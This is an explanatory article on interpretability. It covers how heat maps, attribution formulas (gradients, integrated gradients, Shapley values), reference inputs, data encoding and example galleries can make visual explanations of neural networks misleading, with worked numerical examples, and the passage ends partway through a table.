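# How visual explanations of neural networks can mislead: data representation, sampling, scale and tests of faithfulness

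## From a network's numbers to a picture

A visual explanation of a neural network is a picture that helps people understand what the network does. It might show which part of a photograph led the network to answer "cat", or what sort of input activates one of its inner components. Researchers use these pictures to look for faults in their own models. The pictures also appear in medical imaging and in audits of whether a model treats people fairly.

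A neural network holds numbers, often many millions of them. To turn them into a picture, somebody has to decide which quantities to compute, which ones to keep and how to colour them. These decisions can create a pattern that the network does not have, or hide one that it does. A *display bias* is a systematic gap between what a display suggests about a model and what the model does. Here, *display* means the finished picture or interface that a reader sees.

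### What a network computes

The input to a network is a list of numbers. A grey-scale photograph supplies one number per pixel and a colour photograph three; for text, each word or fragment of a word becomes a list of numbers of its own. The network sends the input through a series of layers, and every layer consists of units that all do the same small calculation. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

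$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = f(z_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the number arriving from unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, $b_j$ is the constant and $f$ is the curve. The result $x_j$ is the unit's *activation*, and it becomes one of the inputs to the next layer. (Researchers also use "unit" for a learned direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of many neurons' activations that they study as one element.) A popular choice of $f$ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. That kink is what makes networks hard to explain. If every $f$ were a straight line, the whole stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and anyone could read the explanation off the weights.

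The last layer produces the output scores. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories produces 1,000 scores, one per category, and a standard formula can convert these into probabilities. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained their network on 1.2 million photographs. An explanation can target either a category's score or its probability, and they chose the score because the probability can also rise when other categories' scores fall.

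### Four kinds of display

A *heat map* lays colour or brightness over a single input, and people read it as showing which parts of the input mattered for the output. Much of the literature calls this a "saliency map". *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a typical example in which a photograph of a cat has its ears highlighted, and the viewer concludes that the ears made the network output "cat".

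An *example gallery* shows the images or passages of text on which a unit has its highest activations, to help readers work out what that unit detects. Some galleries use artificial images optimised to make the activation as high as possible.

A *projection* is a scatter plot with one dot per input. Each dot represents hundreds or thousands of activations reduced to two or three coordinates, and viewers use the plot to judge which inputs the network treats as similar. Intuition is a poor guide to what this reduction does. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of the bell curve, which has most of its mass near the centre in one or two dimensions. In very many dimensions, nearly all of it lies in a thin shell at a distance from the centre.

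Finally, an *information-flow diagram* shows parts of the network as nodes joined by arrows. It is meant to show how something in the input reached and affected the output, and it is common in work on language models.

### Six steps from model to reader

However different these displays look, their makers go through much the same sequence of decisions.

| Step | What someone decides | What can go wrong |
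|---|---|---|
| Encode the input | How the data become numbers or categories | A coarse category hides a value that the model relies on |
| Choose a comparison | Which input, or set of inputs, counts as "nothing there" | An odd comparison makes an ordinary feature look remarkable, or the reverse |
| Compute a quantity | Which formula stands for "mattered" | The formula answers a different question from the reader's |
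| Select or summarise | Which examples, features or units to keep | The items on show misrepresent the ones left out |
| Scale and draw | Colour range, cut-offs, resolution | Weak and strong effects come out looking alike |
| Read | What to conclude | The reader infers more than the formula measured |

The comparison can be a single *reference input*, such as an all-black image, or a *background sample*, which is a set of data points used instead. The selection step is often misleading. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that a chart of the ten most important features can omit a whole group of closely related features because none makes the list alone, even if their combined contribution would.

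The heat maps of Simonyan and colleagues illustrate all six steps. The researchers encoded each photograph as pixel values centred on zero. They compared it with the same photograph after a vanishingly small change to one pixel, and calculated the rate at which the class score responds to that change. A colour pixel has three such rates, for red, green and blue, so they kept the one with the largest absolute value. They then averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph and drew the averages as brightness. They expected bright pixels to mark where the object was.

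Ancona and colleagues note that dropping the sign removes the difference between evidence for a category and evidence against it. A pixel that lowers the "cat" score can then look as bright as one that raises it, and nothing in the picture would alert a viewer to this.

### Three ways to compute an attribution

An *attribution* is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to one output. The formulas below define "contributed" in different ways.

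The rate of change in the maps just described is the *gradient*, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$: the change in the score $S_c$ for category $c$ per unit of change in input $x_i$, when the change is tiny. Simonyan and colleagues justify it by starting from a score that is a plain weighted sum of pixels. There, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any given photograph a weighted sum approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights of that approximation. So the gradient measures sensitivity near one input. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) glosses a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at", which is a good deal more than sensitivity. (Grad-CAM, a popular relative, applies gradients to the coarser grid of an inner layer.)

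*Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the input value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Ancona and colleagues use an example of two investments to show that this product and the gradient alone suit different questions. Suppose a person's capital in ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums invested today. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment is the better choice for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. If the person has 100,000 in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000 (the paper misprints the latter as 1,000). The first investment now ranks higher, which is the right answer for someone asking where the final 115,000 came from. A third method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

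The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on it, with input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

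Here $N$ is the set of all features and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. A common way to calculate it is to hold those features at their actual values, fill in the rest from each member of the background sample in turn, and average the outputs. The expression in square brackets is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$.

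That change usually depends on which features are already in the group, so the formula sums over all groups. The fraction in front is the group's weight. It is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed one at a time in random order. With three features, the empty group has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature groups has weight 1/6, and the pair has weight 1/3, for a total of 1. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the background sample.

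For a linear score the sum collapses. Take $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and let $m_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the background sample. With only the features in $S$ known,

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{k \in S} w_k x_k + \sum_{k \notin S} w_k m_k$$

Adding feature $i$ replaces the term $w_i m_i$ with $w_i x_i$ and leaves everything else alone. The bracket therefore equals $w_i(x_i - m_i)$ whatever the group, and since the weights of the groups add up to 1,

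$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - m_i)$$

or weight times (value minus background mean). Aas and colleagues prove the same formula for a version of $v$ in which the known features also inform the guess about the unknown ones; in that version the proof requires the features to be independent of each other.

Suppose the people in the background sample hold on average 90,000 in the first investment and 3,000 in the second. Then the same model and the same investor yield three quite different charts.

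| Attribution | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Shapley value | +10,500 | −20,000 |

The Shapley row starts from the average outcome of 124,500 and accounts for the shortfall of 9,500. If the comparison had been an investor with nothing, the Shapley row would have matched gradient times input exactly. All the rows are correct, and a bar chart headed "importance" could show any of them.

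*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the correct procedure is to compute attributions against each background point separately and then average them. Comparing the input only with the average background point is safe only for linear models. Suppose a unit turns negative numbers into zero, the background points are −1 and 1, and the input is 1. Against the average point, 0, the input gets an attribution of 1. Against the two points separately, it gets 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. This procedure is one choice among several. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) observe in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that there are many ways to define $v$ and that they give very different results, even though people often defend the Shapley value as the only method with certain desirable properties.

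### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually produces its output, and *plausible* if it looks convincing to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

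An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give a fictional example, a heat map over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions when punctuation is highlighted, which would improve their decisions. But the map would misrepresent the model every time, since the highlighted text had nothing to do with the output.

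The same caution applies to the heat maps of Simonyan and colleagues. They used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without object locations. This result is decent evidence that bright pixels tend to fall on the object, but much weaker evidence that they show how the network reached its answer. A person judging the map would want the object to light up whether or not the map showed that.

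Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also think strict faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed way to answer that question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and give results that can vary by task and model.

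### Bias in the display and unfairness in the model

Display bias is a fault in the picture of a model. In discussions of AI, "bias" usually means unfairness, such as a model treating people worse because of their age or race. Even a picture of a fair model can have display bias, but display bias can also hide a model's unfairness.

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) show that grouping the data differently can change an explanation even when the model stays the same. Their model predicts from census-type data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. It is a collection of decision trees, but SHAP also applies to neural networks. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. The researchers then changed only the data used for the explanation, sorting ages into twelve intervals of equal width and replacing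 each age with the median of its interval. Age dropped to fifth place. The attributions still added up to the model's actual decision, so checking the total would not have revealed a problem. A lender worried about an age-discrimination claim could use this grouping to make age look less important and describe it as routine data preparation.

The linear formula suggests how this can happen. A smaller distance from the background mean gives a smaller attribution, and an age of 30 may be far from that mean while "under 50" is close to it. With twelve intervals, however, an age moves by only a few years, so distance from the mean is probably not the full explanation. Decision trees split the data at thresholds, and a small move across a threshold can change the output a lot.

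Sundararajan and Najmi show that some versions of the Shapley value also give credit to a feature that the model never uses, if it is correlated with one that the model does use. An auditor could then accuse a model of relying on a characteristic that it ignores. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that redesigning the display of a tabular model changed how biased people thought it was, even when the attributions stayed the same. Correll and Havens (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed people a model that failed every Black man and passed everyone else. The more irrelevant detail they put around its predictions, the more likely people were to call it fair, although all of the detail was accurate.

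## How inputs are encoded and what they are compared with

For a linear score, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and the background mean. Training fixes the weight, but whoever makes the explanation can change the other two numbers by recording the value differently or picking a different background. This changes the chart without changing the model.

### Grouping values

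Suppose a lender's model computes

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{age} + \text{other terms}$$

and the background sample consists of four people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60, whose mean age is 45. A 30-year-old applicant gets an age attribution of 0.1 × (30 − 45) = −1.5. If the next largest attribution is −1.2, say for a short employment history, age heads the chart as the main reason for a low score.

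Now the lender sorts ages into two groups and replaces each age with its group's value, 35 or 55. The background ages become 35, 35, 55 and 55, so their mean is still 45, but the applicant's age becomes 35. The age attribution shrinks to 0.1 × (35 − 45) = −1.0, and employment history now ranks first.

The bars in the second chart correctly add up to the score of a nonexistent 35-year-old applicant. The model gives a 35-year-old 0.5 more than a 30-year-old, which accounts for the missing half point.

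Hwang and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in real data. Their main dataset covered 46,144 people in Virginia in 2018, with eight features for each person. A second dataset, on public health insurance, covered 25,524 people with sixteen features each. All the models were tree-based XGBoost classifiers, not neural networks.

Age fell from first place to fifth for one person because the grouping changed, while the model stayed the same. The paper gives the original weight of age as 0.99 in one place and −0.59 in another, so the ranks are safer to rely on than the sizes. Its test of whether an explanation agrees with the model is also fairly loose, since the attributions only have to add up to the same yes-or-no decision. The lender's half point would pass that test unless the applicant was close to the cut-off.

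The wider experiments varied the number of age groups and whether the groups covered equal age ranges or held equal numbers of people. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, which is possible with eight features because each category of a categorical feature had its own column. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places. The average attribution to age increased with the number of groups. The researchers also found that merging the White and Asian categories, or the White and Black categories, could bring the attribution to race close to zero.

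These wider results are harder to interpret because, for most of them, the researchers trained a new model on each version of the data. A model that receives only two age groups cannot treat a 30-year-old differently from a 40-year-old in the same group, so a chart that gives age a smaller bar may well be right. The case with the fixed model is clearer evidence of display bias. It is also the clearest example of the danger for an auditor, because an explanation that puts Black and White applicants in one category cannot show whether the model treats them differently.

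Many programs split a categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns, so that "smoker" becomes one column for yes and another for no. Hwang and colleagues point out that an explanation can then attribute a non-smoker's low cancer risk to both columns or to only one. To measure the influence of race, they added up the attributions of all its columns. A chart that lists the columns separately would show several short bars, and a reader might not notice that together they outweigh everything else.

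Very precise values can also distort an explanation. One version of the Shapley value uses the known features to estimate the unknown ones. The simplest way to compute it is to average the model's output over the people in the data who share the known values exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi describe what happens when no two people share any value, as could be the case if a hospital recorded every measurement to many decimal places. Once a single feature is known, the only matching person is the patient whose score is being explained. The first feature revealed therefore gets the entire difference from the average, and the rest get nothing. Each feature comes first in equally many orderings, so averaging over the orderings gives them all the same attribution. With ten features and a score 8 above average, each would get 0.8.

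Sundararajan and Najmi applied this version to a linear model of diabetes progression with ten features, seven of which the model ignored. They report that a tiny amount of noise in the data would give body mass index and sex identical attributions, although the model relies heavily on body mass index. Near matches can be counted as matches to fix this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. They found different results at 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

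### The same input under different numbers

Grouping discards information, but an explanation can change even when the encoding loses none. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed this by constructing pairs of networks that receive the same images encoded as different numbers and always give the same outputs.

The construction is short. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. Add a constant $m$ to every input, and subtract $w \cdot m$ from the unit's own constant to compensate:

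$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The unit's sum is unchanged, so every later layer receives the same numbers. The gradient is also unchanged, because a fixed shift does not affect how the output responds to a small change in the input. Gradient times input does change, because it multiplies the gradient by the number used to encode the input.

The model $3x$ outputs 6 at $x = 2$. If the input is instead encoded as $x' = x + 10$, the equivalent model is $3x' - 30$ and the same input becomes $x' = 12$. The output is still 6 and the gradient is still 3, but gradient times input changes from 3 × 2 = 6 to 3 × 12 = 36.

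Kindermans and colleagues did the same with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One version received pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the other received pixels coded from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed because any pixel with the value 0 is also 0 in the map. The digits are white on black, so the background vanishes in the first coding. In the second, the white strokes vanish and the background can appear. A viewer could easily conclude that the first network uses the digit and the second uses the space around it.

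Averaging the maps over many noisy copies of the image is a popular way to make them look cleaner, but the averaged maps were just as sensitive to the shift as the underlying method.

Kindermans and colleagues consider an explanation unreliable if it changes in response to something that does not change the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi set a similar requirement that the attribution to temperature, for example, should not depend on whether it was measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But they also require the comparison point to be converted along with the input. Gradient times input implicitly compares the input with zero. In the first model, this comparison point is $x = 0$, which corresponds to $x' = 10$ in the second. Measured from there, the attribution in the second model is 3 × (12 − 10) = 6, as before. The figure of 36 is correct for a comparison with $x' = 0$.

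So the problem comes from keeping the reference at zero when zero no longer means the same thing. Results from the two digit networks support this. With integrated gradients, a method that lets the user choose the reference, an all-zero reference gave the networks different maps, but a black reference gave them identical maps because its value matched each network's coding of black, which is 0 in one and −1 in the other.

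Researchers often subtract the average from each input before training, so that zero represents the average input. Gradient times input might therefore compare a photograph with a black image or with an average one, depending on preprocessing that the heat map does not show.

### A reference for "nothing there"

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to fix a weakness of the plain gradient. Suppose a model's output rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would show the input as irrelevant, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Image networks often behave this way. Once a goldfinch is clearly visible, making it slightly clearer hardly changes the network's goldfinch score.

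Their solution is to start from a reference input $x'$, move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and average the gradients met along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along the path, and the bracket in front is how far that feature has moved. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps, and comparing the total of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$ shows whether that was enough.

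Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference input that contains no signal and gets a score near zero from the network. They recommend a black image for photographs and, for text, a list of zeros in place of each word. The zeros match no real word, but the researchers argue that this works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

With a black reference, any pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the network responds to it. If black is coded as 0, then $x'_i = 0$ for every pixel and $x_i = 0$ for a black one, so the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. For a very dark pixel with a value of 0.05, the formula multiplies the average gradient by 0.05.

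Sturmfels and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), show the effect of a black reference on a photograph of a killer whale. The network identified the animal correctly, but the heat map left its black parts dark. Any other single colour has the same drawback. With a white reference, the white patches would disappear instead. The whale's black parts are present in the photograph, so leaving them dark can't be defended on the grounds that a method should not highlight what is missing.

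In their starker medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and someone explains its predictions using a reference of all zeros. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be dead or dying, yet the attribution to blood sugar is 0, because the value equals the reference.

The attributions are even more misleading for more realistic patients. Suppose the model adds up the risks from separate measurements, and the risk from blood sugar keeps rising as the level approaches zero. Completeness then makes the attribution for blood sugar equal to the risk at the patient's level minus the risk at zero. This difference is negative for a patient whose level is dangerously low but above zero, so the chart would show the low blood sugar as *reducing* the patient's risk. That is correct relative to a blood sugar of zero, but a doctor would not ask for that comparison.

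*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) also objects to black images because most trained networks have seen hardly anything like them. A good reference would have to suit every input and resemble real data, and the paper suggests that none may exist.

### Alternatives to a black image

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several substitutes on photographs. Each avoids some fault of the constant colour and brings in another.

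| Reference | How to make it | What it does to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Give every pixel the same value | Hides parts of the object that have that colour |
| Maximum distance | Give each pixel the permitted value farthest from its own | Compares the image with something close to its own negative |
| Blurred | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Favours edges and texture over smooth areas |
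| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the permitted range | Hides a few pixels at random, different ones each time |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image itself | Treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated |
| Average over training images | Make a map against each of many real images and average them | Compares the image with typical ones, and takes longer to compute reliably |

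The maximum-distance reference guarantees, as intended, that no pixel equals its reference, but it can no longer stand for missing information because it reveals much of the original image. It also makes attributions jump at mid-grey, so two practically indistinguishable greys can get attributions with opposite signs. For example, suppose a pixel has weight 4 in a linear score, with black at 0 and white at 1. A pixel of 0.49 is farthest from white, so its attribution is 4 × (0.49 − 1) = −2.04. A pixel of 0.51 is farthest from black, so its attribution is 4 × (0.51 − 0) = +2.04.

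A blurred copy of a photograph is an appealing comparison image because it looks to people like the original with information removed. But in a patch of even colour, every pixel already equals the average of its neighbours, so blurring doesn't change it and its attribution is close to zero. The resulting map tends to trace outlines, and this distortion is hard to spot because people find outlines convincing.

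If the reference is random noise, some of its pixels will be close to the actual ones by chance. The usual remedy is to average over many draws, or over many real images. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) argues for real images because no single pixel value then has to be treated as unimportant. This seems broadly right for a network, where the gradients differ from path to path, so positive and negative contributions seldom cancel completely. It does not hold for a linear score, where only the mean of the references matters. If the training images average 0.5 at some position, a black pixel there can receive attribution, but a mid-grey one gets zero, just as a black pixel does with a black reference.

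Gaussian noise is a more extreme case, because the references lie evenly around the image. For a linear score, the differences cancel at every pixel and the averaged map tends to zero everywhere, apart from the effect of keeping values within the permitted range. Whatever remains in a network's map comes from how its response curves near the image. The noise also makes neighbouring pixels less alike than they usually are in real photographs. Sturmfels and colleagues suspect that this is why noise-based maps look so smooth. If they are right, the smoothness comes partly from the choice of reference, and a viewer would be wrong to take it as a sign of quality.

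Trying several references and keeping the map that looks best can be badly misleading. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with images of digits in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the answer. Their network relied heavily on that corner and was right more than 99% of the time. Averaging integrated gradients over training images highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produced a neat outline of the digit that most people would have preferred.

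Numerical comparisons have not identified a best reference either. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. References drawn from uniform noise or training images did well, but the blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. They declined to name a best choice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores for three references on 500 photographs, with higher scores meant to indicate better maps.

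| Method | Black (zero) | Average colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| A variant labelled GIG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| The paper's own method | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, changing the reference from black to blurred nearly doubles the score. The paper presents this as a reason to prefer its own method, whose scores vary much less. The best reference also differs by row. It is blurred for the first method, average colour for the second and black for the third. So a recommendation that holds for one method may not hold for another, at least by this measure.

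### Different references, different questions

The most common reply to this is that nothing has gone wrong, because an attribution explains why the model gave one output instead of another, and the reference sets that alternative.

If the lender goes back to raw ages but compares the applicant with a younger background whose mean age is 35, the age attribution becomes 0.1 × (30 − 35) = −0.5. Age then ranks below employment history, provided the average employment history in the background has not changed. With a mean age of 25, the attribution becomes +0.5, and age counts in the applicant's favour. Each of these charts correctly explains why the applicant scores differently from a typical person of the background's mean age, whether that is 45, 35 or 25.

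In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a small neural network on climate simulations to estimate the underlying global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, and to ignore natural year-to-year variation. For a simulated 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C. The researchers then explained that prediction relative to four different references.

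| Reference | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Areas that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4 | Tropics and subtropics, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

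The first map shows that heat stored at low latitudes keeps the planet above freezing point. The second shows what made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century. A climate scientist might want either explanation. The simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the third map did not highlight it, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore this kind of natural variation.

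Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks gave nearly identical maps whenever they used the same reference. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that researchers who compare methods without matching the references may blame the methods for a difference that the references caused.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) provides further support. Higgs, Jones and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose chaotic solution traces a two-lobed butterfly shape. Because the equations are known, the researchers could apply the formula for each explanation method directly to them and compare the results with the network's. Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients each agreed best with the same method applied to the equations. The gradient methods and the gradient-times-input methods were almost uncorrelated with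 each other (−0.08 to 0.02) when the sign of each attribution was taken into account. If the methods were rough attempts at one true explanation, they would be expected to agree much more.

Higgs and colleagues also changed the reference. The two lobes looked about equally important when the reference was the system's average state. With an extreme state at the far left as the reference, the left lobe looked less important and importance increased towards the right. They write that "neither picture is wrong" and add that a variable may look important simply because its value is far from the reference.

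This is a good defence of the formula, but it justifies a displayed heat map only if the reader knows what the input was compared with. Somebody who sees a heat map labelled "killer whale" will probably want to know which parts of the picture made the network recognise a whale. A map made with a black reference cannot show whether the whale's black skin contributed, and the reader could not tell this from the map. Mamalakis and colleagues found that papers in their field typically do not discuss the reference.

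Some comparisons are also hard to interpret because they use inputs that are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A network can respond to such inputs in arbitrary ways. The climate network was not trained on any map of zeros. Its output of about 0°C for that map was reasonable, but the training did not guarantee it, and the 15.4 degrees to be explained depend on it. Similarly, the Lorenz system never visits the all-zero state.

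Even with a realistic reference, attribution methods can evaluate the network on unrealistic inputs. Integrated gradients includes the network's responses to images along a straight line between the reference and the input, and the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. SHAP may combine some features of one person with the rest of another's and produce an unrealistic case, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage. Higgs and colleagues consider it well established that both methods use unrealistic inputs when features are correlated, but they say it is still unknown how much this distorts attributions in realistic climate and weather models.

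The defence that each explanation answers a different question does not apply to grouped ages. The three explanations with different backgrounds all explained the applicant's actual score. Grouping treated the 30-year-old applicant as a 35-year-old, so it explained a different person's score.

### Choosing a reference

Mamalakis and colleagues think the choice of reference is easier when a network sorts inputs into categories. The categories already provide the alternatives for comparison, so a single reference that carries no information should be enough. Experience with photographs gives some reason to doubt this, since black, blur and noise could each be said to carry no information, yet each affects the map differently.

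Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that an input is neutral only if the network's output does not favour one category over another, so the reference has to lie on the boundary between categories. Their algorithm searches for points on that boundary and selects the best one for each input by a fixed criterion. They tested it only on synthetic data.

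The proposal rules out many poor references but still leaves many points on the boundary to choose from. Suppose a model accepts an applicant when $x_1 + x_2$ is above 0, and the applicant has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. The points (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5) all lie on the boundary. The attributions are 2 and 1 when measured from the first point, but 1 and 2 when measured from the second, which reverses the ranking. They are 1.5 each when measured from the third, which is the closest to the applicant. The attributions therefore depend heavily on the criterion for selecting a point, and that criterion needs its own justification. Sundararajan and colleagues had also warned that an input with a neutral score can still contain signal, which then appears in the map.

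Other researchers avoid relying on a single reference. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new variant of integrated gradients, sorts the existing remedies into averaging over many references, constructing sets of them and giving candidates different weights. Averaging makes an explanation less dependent on one odd choice, but someone still has to choose the pool of references. In the lender's example, changing the pool alone changed −1.5 to −0.5.

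In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a heat map or ranking, including the reference, what counts as an absent feature and the path between reference and input. Disclosure matters all the more because people can deliberately choose an encoding or reference that makes an explanation misleading.

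Higgs and colleagues likewise ask researchers to report the reference used for every attribution. They recommend choosing a realistic reference, such as one from the training data or an observed situation with similar large-scale conditions, and treating strongly correlated features as a group.

They tried one such realistic comparison, drawing the background for each state of the Lorenz system only from nearby real states. The resulting map resembled the plain gradient map, with the highest importance where the two lobes meet. This is expected because a comparison with near neighbours measures how the forecast responds to small changes, which is roughly what the gradient measures. A user who wanted to know why a forecast differs from an average day would have to return to a more distant reference and accept that the path to it may cross states that never occur.

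## Which examples are chosen to represent a unit

A heat map explains the output for one input. Learning what a unit responds to in general requires looking at many inputs, and a dataset may contain millions. In practice people look at ten or twenty, so the unit's apparent meaning depends on how those inputs are chosen.

To make a standard example gallery, a researcher ranks the inputs in a dataset by how strongly they activate the unit and displays the top few. If most of them show dogs, the unit is labelled a "dog detector". Leavitt and Morcos warn that these displays encourage viewers to make assumptions that may not have been checked. Viewers may assume that the examples are representative of the unit's behaviour and that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's task.

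### What the top of the ranking leaves out

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 texts and a unit is active on 1,000 of them. 100 of the active texts are about theme A, with activations between 8 and 10, and the other 900 are about theme B, with activations between 2 and 6. A gallery of the top 20 or top 100 texts will contain only theme A. Anyone who labels the unit from either gallery will expect it to be inactive on theme B, although 90% of the texts that activate it are about theme B.

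A text with an activation of 9 influences the next layer more than a text with an activation of 4, so it is reasonable to give strong activations more weight. But if 100 texts on theme A average 9 and 900 texts on theme B average 4, their activations add up to 900 and 3,600. Theme B, which the gallery omits, then accounts for four-fifths of what the unit passes on over the whole dataset. However, a unit in the next layer might respond only to inputs above 7, in which case only theme A would affect it. The ranking doesn't show which theme matters more, because it contains no information about the rest of the network.

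### A neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers tested whether single neurons in its final layer had meanings that people could understand. Many seemed to when tested with one dataset, but their meanings changed when the researchers used a different dataset with the same model. Their main example is neuron 221.

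| Dataset | Sentences | What the top examples for neuron 221 have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Each theme would have been convincing to someone who saw only that dataset.

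To find out how common this was, the researchers added a fourth dataset, 203,736 items from Wikipedia at large, and asked annotators to note any pattern in sets of ten sentences. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a feature such as length. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of the layer's 768 neurons), or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones. Two people judged every set.

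| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
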